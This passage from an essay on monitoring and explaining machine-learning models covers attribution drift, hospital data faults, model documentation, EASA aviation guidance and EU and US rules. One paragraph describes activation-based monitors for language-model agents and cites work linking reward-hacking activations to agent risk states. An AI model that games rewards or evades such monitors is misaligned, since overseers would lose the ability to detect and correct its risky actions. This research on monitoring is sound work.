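| Readings given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Partner's current and temperature | 2% |
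| Live current, partner's temperature | 10% |
| Partner's current, live temperature | 3% |
| Live current and temperature | 15% |

The shift in current adds 8 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, an average of 10. The shift in temperature adds 1 point if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, an average of 3. Together they account for the whole rise of 13 points. Current accounts for most of it, so the team knows to start with those readings.

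In this example, XPE finds a problem that confidence-based performance estimation would miss, because that method assumes the predicted 15% is correct. But XPE works here only because heat raised the readings without making the motors more likely to fail. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probability of each outcome differs by no more than ε between partners, the estimated average error is wrong by at most 2ε, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. If the extra current damaged the motors, which the team can't determine from the readings alone, ε would be large and the estimate could be badly wrong.

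XPE worked well on images. Decker and colleagues took four sets of pictures, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and added eight kinds of damage, such as fog, spatter and random noise. They restored parts of each picture and measured how much of the model's error disappeared. XPE's scores had correlations of 0.25 to 0.82 with this recovery. They also tested a simple comparison of attributions before and after the damage, which is close to what the commercial services monitor. Its correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.32, and three-quarters were below 0.1.

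Another experiment used a model that recognised spoken digits but was trained only on male speakers. As the share of women in the test recordings rose, XPE attributed more of the drop in performance to the frequencies that distinguish male and female voices. This would help a team notice that its training data had left out a group of people, even without a record of who was speaking.

Results were much weaker for data in tables, the kind used by the maintenance desk and by many hospital models. Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared XPE's score for that column with the true change in error. They ran eight tests, using four datasets and two types of model. The correlation was 0.12 or lower in seven tests and 0.43 in the other. XPE did better than the simple comparison of attributions in all eight, but a correlation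 of 0.05 would be little help in deciding which sensor to inspect.

### Faults and shifts in hospital data

Hospital records provide better evidence for this view. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees*, built a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take and ran it on later records as if the hospital had been using it. They divided the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features to see whether each feature had made a prediction better or worse.

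To test the method, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the records. The swap was not visible in the model's average error, but the error attributed to one of the rooms changed sharply when the swap began. Another plot showed a temporary spike in the error attributed to general anaesthesia, caused by corrupted hospital data that nobody had recognised. A third plot showed a slow drift in the error attributed to atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm.

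Supporters of this view hope for discoveries like the anaesthesia fault. The average error had hidden it, and the plot pointed to a single field in the records. But the method requires the true outcome of each case. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a bank would have to wait for its borrowers to default, so it would get the same warning years late.

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) looked at a much more obvious change, the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. They trained a model on pre-pandemic emergency attendances to identify patients likely to need admission, then tested it on attendances during the pandemic. The model was somewhat worse at distinguishing patients who needed admission from those who didn't. They proposed using changes in the features' attributions as an extra sign that the model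 needed retraining, and as a way to spot new health risks.

Since the model had not changed, its attributions could shift only because the patients had. If more people arrived short of breath, for example, breathlessness would account for more of the model's predictions. A count of symptoms would show the same increase, but a hospital records many symptoms, and attributions help staff pick out the ones that affect predicted admissions. Attributions can't show how much accuracy the model has lost. To measure that, Duckworth and colleagues needed to know which patients the hospital had admitted.

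Evidence from other kinds of operation is more limited. In *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, Arganda-Carreras reports that attributions helped detect irregular behaviour in a model for port surveillance. The tests used simulated problems, such as too many obstacles or attacks on vessels, and the method needed more powerful hardware.

### Changes that attributions cannot show

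SHAP calculates the attributions for a prediction from the model, the readings for that case and the reference set, without using the true outcome. If the model, the reference set and the distribution of the readings all stay the same, the distribution of the attributions cannot change either, however often the model is wrong.

Suppose the railway fits a new supplier's door motors across the whole fleet. The new motors draw the same current as the old ones but sometimes fail without warning. Over the next 10,000 train-days, the desk sees the same pattern of readings, raises the same 575 alerts and gets the same attributions. But the number of failures doubles from 100 to 200, and all the extra failures happen on days with no alert, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%.

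This is pure concept drift, with no change in the readings, so the team would find out only by counting breakdowns. The NDCG score stays at 1, and there is no explanation shift. XPE has no changed feature to which it can attribute a drop in performance, and confidence-based estimation still gives the old performance figure.

In an experiment that seems to contradict this argument, Mougan and colleagues kept the inputs the same, changed how the outcome depended on them, and found that the attributions differed. But they were comparing attributions from two models, the second of which was trained on the new outcomes. A team could use this comparison to check what has changed in a retrained model before putting it into service, but not as an early warning, because they would need the new outcomes to train the second model.

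Pure concept drift may be rare. New motors would probably differ from the old ones in some reading, such as how long a door takes to close, and the attributions might then change for a related reason. A team can't count on that, so it makes more sense to track the attributions of predictions while outcomes are missing, and to switch to the attributions of errors, as Lundberg, Erion and colleagues did, once outcomes arrive. With the new motors, a low current reading would still lower the predicted risk just before some of the failures, and the error attributed to current would rise.

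### When accuracy falls and attributions stay the same

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, set out to show that stable attributions can give a false sense of security. Their framework combines four monitors. The first checks whether the features with the largest SHAP attributions have changed. The second does the same for a surrogate, a single decision tree that imitates the model. The third is a classifier trained to distinguish new data from old, and the fourth is confidence-based performance estimation. If any of them detects a change, the framework calls for an audit.

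They tested it on several datasets with two types of model, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) and XGBoost. In most of the tests, they distorted the inputs with random noise and left the outcomes unchanged. On synthetic data, this lowered the random forest's AUC from 0.947 to 0.846. The five features with the largest SHAP attributions stayed the same and in the same order, so a team watching only those five would have thought nothing was wrong. Only one feature dropped out of the top ten.

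Zafar and colleagues call this covariate drift because they altered only the inputs. But adding noise to the inputs while keeping the outcomes the same also changes the relation between them. If a motor's current sensor becomes erratic, a reading of 8 amps is now a weaker sign that the motor is failing. The model still treats the reading the same way, so the attributions may barely change. The result is therefore close to what we would expect from the argument about concept drift.

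Attributions did change in some of the other tests. When Zafar and colleagues applied a stronger distortion to a dataset on crime in American communities, the random forest's AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.811, and only one of its top three features stayed in the top three. On the synthetic data, the noise that left the random forest's top five features unchanged pushed one feature out of XGBoost's top five. Attribution monitoring evidently catches some losses of accuracy and misses others, and nobody can yet predict which.

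#### Wrongly flagged defendants

Another test used data on defendants from COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest that Rudin criticises. Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race and measured the random forest's false-positive rate, the share of people who were not rearrested but whom it had flagged. The rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group, which anti-discrimination rules are meant to shield, and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the other group. The gap widened from about 28 to 34 percentage points.

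Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the change. Zafar and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relied on stable SHAP results would have approved a model that had become discriminatory. The warning is fair, but an auditor could easily have found the problem without any explanations. The model's accuracy for the protected group fell only from 63.9% to 59.8%, so it must also have flagged many more of the people who really were rearrested. If half the group was rearrested, the share flagged rose by about 28 percentage points. An auditor could have seen that rise by counting the flags in each group, without waiting for outcomes.

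#### Too many alarms

The framework recommended an audit for all 22 combinations of data, noise and model that Zafar and colleagues report, though in several of them the model's performance had hardly dropped. On German credit data, the random forest's AUC was 0.757 both before and after they added one type of noise. On a survey of household spending, it fell from 0.8700 to 0.8699. In both cases the top five SHAP features stayed in the same order, which was the right result because the model still performed about as well as before.

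The surrogate tree reacted far more strongly. In the household survey test, only two of its top five features stayed the same, even though the model's performance had not changed. Zafar and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage, but a single decision tree can change a lot when its training data change slightly, so some of what they observed may be chance. Comparing surrogates trained on two undisturbed samples would show how much.

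The paper doesn't test the framework on data without drift, so the framework's rate of false alarms is unknown. The paper acknowledges the risk of alert fatigue. That risk could be serious, because a false alarm from any one of four monitors triggers the rule. If each monitor raised a false alarm in 5% of weeks, independently of the others, the team would face a needless audit in about 19% of weeks, or roughly ten times a year.

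Only one dataset contained natural drift. It came from the same spending survey, and the models were trained on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell slightly, from 0.859 to 0.845, and its top five SHAP features didn't change. XGBoost's AUC fell further, from 0.856 to 0.829, and one of its top five features dropped out. The attributions changed more for the model whose AUC fell more, as a monitoring team would want. With only two models and one year, this could easily be a coincidence, but the test is more realistic than those with injected noise, and attributions did better in it.

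The maintenance desk should start with simple checks. The team can count alerts, compare them between types of train, and look for sensor readings outside their usual range. A team that skipped the counts and waited for its attributions to change might never have noticed the random forest's decline. Attributions are more useful for deciding what to inspect once a count has changed and hundreds of inputs might be responsible. The hospital's corrupted anaesthesia data show how much time good attributions could save at that point.

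### Looking inside language models

Some organisations now want to monitor language models that carry out tasks in several steps and call on other software. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study such models through their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it works. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), by researchers at the bank Barclays, describes a monitor that reads a model's activations just before each action and estimates whether the model is about to use an outside tool and whether the action carries low, medium or high risk. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, present a podcast in which two of the bank's analysts discuss the approach. A team that adopted it would have to test the risk estimates against what the model then did, just as the desk tests its alerts against breakdowns. *From Reward-Hack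 Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues that the same internal signal can mean different things depending on what the model has just observed and which actions are open to it, so a threshold chosen in one setting may fail in another. It is also unclear how much reading activations helps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, current tools for doing so have given no clear advantage to AI agents that investigate other models, and these agents can also work from a model's behaviour alone.

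## The case for documenting what a model can and cannot do

A monitoring team may discover that most alerts on the day after a repair are false, but this helps technicians only if the team tells them. People who favour documentation think operators need this kind of information more than they need a reason for each output. They would give every operator a short, tested statement of what the model is for, how often it is right in that operator's workplace, where it fails and which uses to avoid. Operators can read it before a shift, when they are not under time pressure, and apply it to every output afterwards.

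Documentation can also prevent a mistake that no explanation of a model's output would reveal. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Some people used it to help choose a patient's first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. Even a perfect explanation of each estimate would not have helped, because the estimates were for patients who had already completed treatment.

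### From model cards to Model Facts

Mitchell and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. It covers the model's basic details and intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, how developers measured that performance, the training and evaluation data, the evaluation results, ethical concerns, and caveats. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the original proposal included two finished cards, one for a model that detects smiling and one for a model that detects toxic language.

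Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for separate groups as well as overall. On the maintenance desk, that would mean telling technicians how much worse the model does on the oldest trains. Model cards were meant for a wide readership, including developers, regulators and potential users. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that they suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model. Similarly, a card that helps a hospital choose between two sepsis models may not help a nurse decide what to do about an alert.

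*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model at Duke University that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team had agreed to use it to start palliative care conversations earlier. Then, at a planning meeting, someone asked whether it could also help choose patients for intensive care, and that question led to a format for presenting model information to clinicians.

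The team wrote a one-page fact sheet about the model and revised it with feedback from colleagues. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* reports that the sheet warns staff not to use the model to prioritise admissions to intensive care or to limit treatment. Doing so could have been dangerous, because someone whom intensive care usually saves might get a low risk score, as patients with asthma did from the pneumonia model, and lose their place.

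Sendak and colleagues developed the idea into a label called Model Facts, which they compare to the product information on food and drugs. The label identifies the model, its version and where it is used, then summarises how the model calculates a score and how well it performed. The most unusual parts are the directions for use and the warnings. Their example label, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, or letting the score assign treatment automatically.

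Sendak and colleagues argue that AUC doesn't help a clinician decide how to respond to an alert. They want performance figures from the local population, a new label whenever another hospital adopts the model, and a committee to approve each label, much as hospital committees oversee medicines. They also warn that the label needs rigorous testing before it is adopted. Duke's innovation institute has nevertheless made such labels part of its machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

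### A sheet for the maintenance desk

A good sheet for the desk's technicians could fit on half a page:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing which trains to inspect each morning |
| Do not use it for | Declaring a train safe. In tests, 20 of 100 failures came without an alert |
| Correct alerts | 80 of 575, or about one in seven |
| Tested on | 200 trains over 50 days in spring, with outdoor temperatures up to 25°C |
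| Weak points | Found only 3 of 10 failures on the oldest trains |
| Missing data | Repairs since the previous evening |
| Version and contact | Version 3, checked on 1 May. Report problems to the monitoring team |

The counts come from the desk's own records, and every line could change what a technician does, unlike an entry such as "performance may vary". The clinicians who spoke to Mingels and colleagues would probably ask for more about the training data. They wanted to know how many patients a model was trained on and which patients the developers had left out, so they could judge whether their own patient resembled those in the training data.

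The sheet can also serve partly as an explanation. Suppose the monitoring team finds that only 2 of 60 alerts were correct when a technician had repaired the door the night before. If the sheet includes that figure, a technician has good reason to check the repair log before pulling the train out of service, even without a list of the inputs that influenced the alert.

But the sheet describes alerts after repairs in general. If the motor was replaced last night and this morning's alert came mainly from the age of the door mechanism, the alert may still be right. A technician with only the sheet might dismiss it, while a faithful attribution would show that the motor reading contributed little to the alert.

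### Aviation's joint design

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced the fullest plan for combining documentation, monitoring and explanation. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, covers aircraft, air traffic services, maintenance and other fields. EASA wrote the paper, which is not law, to show companies what evidence they may have to provide before the agency approves a system.

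EASA classifies systems by how much they do. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can also choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it. EASA sees no need for special explanations with the simplest Level 1 tools, such as a display that makes nearby aircraft easier to see. It does see a need once a tool supports a choice, for example by proposing the best airport for a diversion. SMART, the American traffic tool, would probably count as a tool that supports a choice.

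#### Different explanations for different people

EASA separates the explanations that engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need from those that pilots, controllers and maintenance staff need during their work. Engineers and investigators want to see in detail how the model works internally so they can find bias, errors and regions where it performs badly. EASA expects explanations for operators to build trust and help them understand and anticipate what the system does. Specialists are therefore mainly responsible for finding faults in the model, which is consistent with the case for giving explanations to the monitoring team.

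EASA wants proof that a model works before it is explained. It uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the training process and showing that the model performs well enough on new data. "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical," EASA writes. Supporters of measured performance would also want this proof, but they see it as a reason to do without explanations, not as the foundation for them that EASA describes.

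#### Confidence, limits and records

Six of EASA's numbered objectives ask companies to build checks and records into the system. The examples here apply them to the maintenance desk.

| Objective | What the system should provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | A stated risk of 40%, with its margin of error |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs are within the tested limits | A notice when the temperature reaches 35°C |
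| EXP-06 | A check that outputs are within expected limits | A notice when alerts rise from 11 or 12 a day to 21 |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence is high enough | A notice when the margin of error is too wide |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of those three checks | A log of every notice |
| EXP-09 | A record of operations for later analysis | Readings, scores and the technician's response |

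The check on inputs warns users when the model is operating outside its documented limits. A technician might forget that nobody tested the model above 25°C, but will notice a message when the temperature passes that point. EASA adds that training and instructions should cover how to respond to such messages. Like other monitoring of inputs, the check can't detect pure concept drift.

EASA wants the records to serve the organisation that uses the system, the company that developed it and official accident investigators. They should be detailed enough to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and how the operator interacted with it. If a train failed after an alert, the desk could use the records to find out whether the technician saw the alert. Explanations shown on the screen would be useful for this only if they were saved.

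#### Clarity, relevance, detail and timing

EASA asks companies to first decide what explanation the operator needs for each output (EXP-10). Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and relevant enough for the operator to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests including the system's goal, its data sources, the weight of each factor, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the assumptions behind the training. Those assumptions are the same for every output, so they could go on a sheet.

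The amount of detail should suit the task, the situation and the operator's expertise (EXP-13), and operators should be able to adjust it where the system allows customisation (EXP-14). A controller with seconds to act needs a short explanation. EASA also says that an operator who trusts a system may accept less detail. This could be dangerous, because the controllers most likely to follow a bad recommendation would have the least information to question it with.

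EASA also says companies should choose when an explanation appears (EXP-15) and let operators ask for more (EXP-16). It sees no benefit in explaining an output in real time when time is critical, and would allow the explanation to come afterwards. It argues that operators can use their training to work out why the system did something, and calls this "latent explainability". This is close to what supporters of documentation want, provided the training covers the system's failures as well as its normal behaviour.

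A further objective (EXP-17) requires companies to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA describes how a company might make explanations clear and relevant, but offers no method for ensuring that they are valid. A company could therefore spend a lot of effort deciding when and how to show an explanation without knowing whether it matches the model.

#### The proposed third issue

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3, where the person may supervise remotely or be absent. When no operator is present to read an explanation, the system has to be checked through assurance, monitoring and records instead.

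In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions to put to companies at the start. Several concern a system's limits, including what it should not be used for. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, training and a way to override the system.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act requires much of this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Under Article 13, suppliers must provide instructions covering a system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, technical means of explaining its outputs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for overreliance on it, and disregard its outputs or stop it.

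Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 72 requires suppliers to keep collecting and analysing performance data after the system goes into use. A bank could meet all these duties without showing its staff a feature attribution for every loan, but it would need documentation.

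These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. For aviation, which follows a separate process, EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14.

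### The American reversal

The United States has decided to drop a documentation rule for hospital software. From January 2025, the rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and the plan for monitoring it. As Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, the rule applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. A model that a hospital built for itself could therefore fall outside the rule.

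The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 as part of its HTI-5 package. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the package drew more than 6,400 comments and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support rules unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

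ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to remove, but it did remove the source attributes and the programme's requirement that developers carry out risk management for predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) gives the effective date as 28 December 2026 and notes that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, medical device rules and anti-discrimination laws.

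Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet the tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A large hospital can put the old list of attributes into its next contract. A small one may lack the bargaining power to do this and is less likely to have enough patients to measure the model's performance precisely. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology, so lower prices may not cover the cost of hospitals' extra work.

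A different American rule, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and now takes a more lenient approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

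Documentation can supply part of that basis, such as the method and the evidence behind it, but it can't show a doctor which facts about a particular patient mattered to the recommendation. The legal test also concerns what the software enables a professional to review. A doctor may have access to everything on the list and still accept the recommendation without reviewing any of it.

### Do operators read the documents?

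ONC's main reason for dropping the source attributes was that developers reported little engagement from most clinical users. Developers are not a neutral source, since the rule cost them money. The documents could also be useful even if most clinicians ignored them, because a hospital committee could read a sheet once and reject a bad tool on behalf of every nurse. But that argument supports documentation for committees and doesn't show that operators need it.

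Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and showed them three documents about the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label, and a checklist for reporting models in academic papers. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the label most, although they thought the label left out important information about the training data. None of the three documents seemed sufficient on its own.

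Clinicians said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read much about a model, and they expected people to ignore or forget disclaimers. Of the 26 clinicians whom Mingels and colleagues invited, 18 did not take part, and eight of those also cited lack of time. The eight who did take part were probably more interested in AI than most, so clinicians on busy wards may read even less than the interviews suggest.

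People who read a model's documentation may also not understand it. Clinicians in the study found AUC hard to apply, and one could work out what such measures meant but not whether a given value was good. Mingels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label. Participants wanted figures tied to their decisions and a clear statement of when the model was reliable enough to act on. Sensitivity, precision and a count of false alerts are closer to what they wanted than AUC is.

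On completeness, the experts said that developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely. One explained that a developer with little clinical background can't easily judge which limits are critical. On the maintenance desk, the technicians would be better able to judge this than the developers, who may not know, as the technicians do, that door repairs happen overnight.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. This is some evidence that documentation influences which models people choose. But people usually download a model long before an operator sees its output, so the result isn't evidence of how documentation affects use at work.

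Documentation can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Independent researchers measured a much lower AUC for Epic's sepsis model than the one in the company's information sheet, and Amsterdam's live pilot cast doubt on the public register's claim that Smart Check treated groups equally. In both cases the organisation had published results from its own tests, and the model did worse under other conditions.

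Keeping a sheet current is harder than writing it. The old American rule included an annual review, according to Legal 500. Under a yearly schedule, the maintenance desk's technicians could spend the whole hot summer reading that one alert in seven is correct, when the true rate had fallen to about one in thirteen.

### When paperwork replaces understanding

These findings support the serious objection that an organisation can produce a complete sheet, file it and consider its duty done although no operator has learned anything from it. If a nurse then follows a bad alert, the hospital can protect itself and shift the blame to her by pointing to a warning she had no time to read. Sendak and colleagues are aware of the problem and quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that information is easy to publish but hard to make accessible and intelligible to those who need it.

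The best reply is to give operators the relevant documentation without making them search for it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that regulators keep the source attributes but require them in a machine-readable form, with version numbers, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors can check them continuously. On the maintenance desk, the software could then print the latest precision from the monitoring team's records beside each alert. It could also check each alert against the repair log and add the warning about new motors only where it applies.

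Some of the experts Mingels and colleagues interviewed would go further and block the model outside its intended use. Clinicians disagreed. One pointed out that some 72-year-old patients are healthier than their age suggests, and thought a doctor should decide whether the model applies. Others worried that pop-up warnings would add to the many they already see. Blocking makes sense when a sensor has failed and the model has no usable data. For a patient just outside the tested age range, a short notice leaves the doctor free to use information the model doesn't have.

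Supporters of documentation also need to show that it changes decisions, as they would demand of any explanation. Researchers tested drug facts boxes, which partly inspired the Model Facts label, in several randomised trials, and that precedent is encouraging. But in 2026 Mingels and colleagues still described Model Facts as not thoroughly tested. A railway could start by giving some technicians the half-page sheet, others a two-line version beside each alert, and a third group only the alerts. It should then count how many false alerts and how many correct ones each group rejects the morning after a repair.

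## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

A railway that adds reasons to its alerts should check that the reasons describe the model correctly before it tests whether technicians benefit from them. EASA asks companies to ensure this but gives no method. Researchers have developed several methods, all of which compare the explanation with the model rather than with the train's actual condition. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model even when the model is wrong about a door motor.

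### How researchers test faithfulness

The simplest test is to alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes, as BMW's developers did with random values. But the altered case may be unlike anything in the training data. If the test replaces a high motor current with a low one and leaves the motor temperature high, the model receives a combination that real motors rarely produce. Its response may have little to do with how it scores real trains.

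Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe an alternative called Remove and Retrain, in which researchers delete the top-ranked features from the data and train the model again. This avoids strange combinations of feature values, but it tests a new model instead of the original. If motor temperature carries most of the same information as current, the new model can use temperature and lose almost no accuracy, even if the original depended entirely on current. Krishna and colleagues also point out that people who explain a model often have no access to it, so they can't retrain it.

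In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any explanation of a trained model should pass. They applied them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's output. The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

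Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in any picture without a trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. Some other methods gave mixed results, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up these responses along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. A radiologist judging such a map by eye could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

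Passing these tests doesn't prove that a map is correct, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong, and failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. It used pictures containing more than one object and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so a correct map would highlight only the object that decided the answer. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test.

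That experiment also shows how to test an explanation against a model whose workings are known. The maintenance desk could run a similar test on its additive model, since the table of contributions already shows what each reading adds. A method that gets those contributions wrong should not be used on a black box. This is an easy test to pass, though, and there is usually no correct answer against which to check an explanation of the black box itself.

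### Two readings that rise together

Correlated features make it hard to define a correct explanation. Suppose a model adds three points to a train's risk score for every amp of door-motor current above the fleet average, and doesn't use motor temperature. This morning, one train's door motor draws one amp more than average, so the train's score is three points above average. The motor is also very hot, and in past records, motors that hot drew 1.6 amps more than average.

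SHAP's result depends on how the software fills in a missing reading. Researchers call it the marginal approach when the values come from all past records, and the conditional approach when they come only from similar ones. The table gives points above the fleet average:

| | Filled from all records | Filled from similar records |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reading known | 0 | 0 |
| Only current known | 3 | 3 |
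| Only temperature known | 0 | 4.8 |
| Both known | 3 | 3 |
| **Attribution to current** | 3 | 0.6 |
| **Attribution to temperature** | 0 | 2.4 |

In the right-hand column, temperature adds 4.8 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 2.4. Current adds 3 points if it comes first and subtracts 1.8 if it comes second, an average of 0.6. Temperature therefore ranks first, although the model never uses it.

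The arithmetic in both columns is correct. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that, for linear models, the marginal approach always gives an unused feature zero, but the conditional approach can give it credit unless it is independent of the other features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) states that the two approaches agree when features are uncorrelated.

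A technician who saw "motor temperature" at the top of the list might cool the motor and expect the alert to clear, but the score would not change if the current stayed the same. The temperature is still a useful clue, because hot motors usually draw too much current. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, and that a different approach worked better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biology. Someone who wants to change a model's output needs to know which inputs it uses, while someone looking for the cause of a fault may learn more from readings that tend to go together.

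The conditional approach avoids unrealistic combinations of readings, but it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls intractable except in special cases.

Retraining can also change which reading gets the credit. If temperature and current always rose in step, a model that used only temperature could give every train the same score as a model that used only current. Under the marginal approach, switching between these models would change the top reason from temperature to current, or the reverse, while the alerts stayed the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports that feature rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of 77 public datasets. Others should check that figure before anyone relies on it, but the mechanism is simple enough to take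 seriously. The desk could avoid much of the confusion by listing the two readings as one item, "motor current and temperature, which usually rise together".

The choice of baseline can change whether a feature appears to raise or lower the score. Decker and colleagues describe a common alternative to using past records, which is to replace every missing feature with a single fixed value. Suppose a motor draws 6 amps and the fleet average is 8. The current lowers the score by six points if the baseline is the average, but raises it by 18 if the baseline is zero. A technician who sees only "current: +18" would think the motor was drawing too much current.

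### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

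The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP did agree closely on images divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

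Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. If a motor's current is exactly average, SHAP attributes nothing to it, because it doesn't move the score away from the average. A gradient gives the same current a weight of three, because one more amp would add three points to the score. Both are correct, but an operator who sees a list of "important features" can't tell which measure it uses.

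Data scientists' responses to disagreement are more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When Kernel SHAP was one of the options, they chose it about two-thirds of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the fourteen participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

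Choosing the more intuitive explanation defeats much of the purpose of explaining a model. People could tell the text classifier was faulty because its reliance on the word "Posting" looked absurd. A data scientist who had preferred a second, more sensible-looking explanation would have missed the fault.

### The impossibility result

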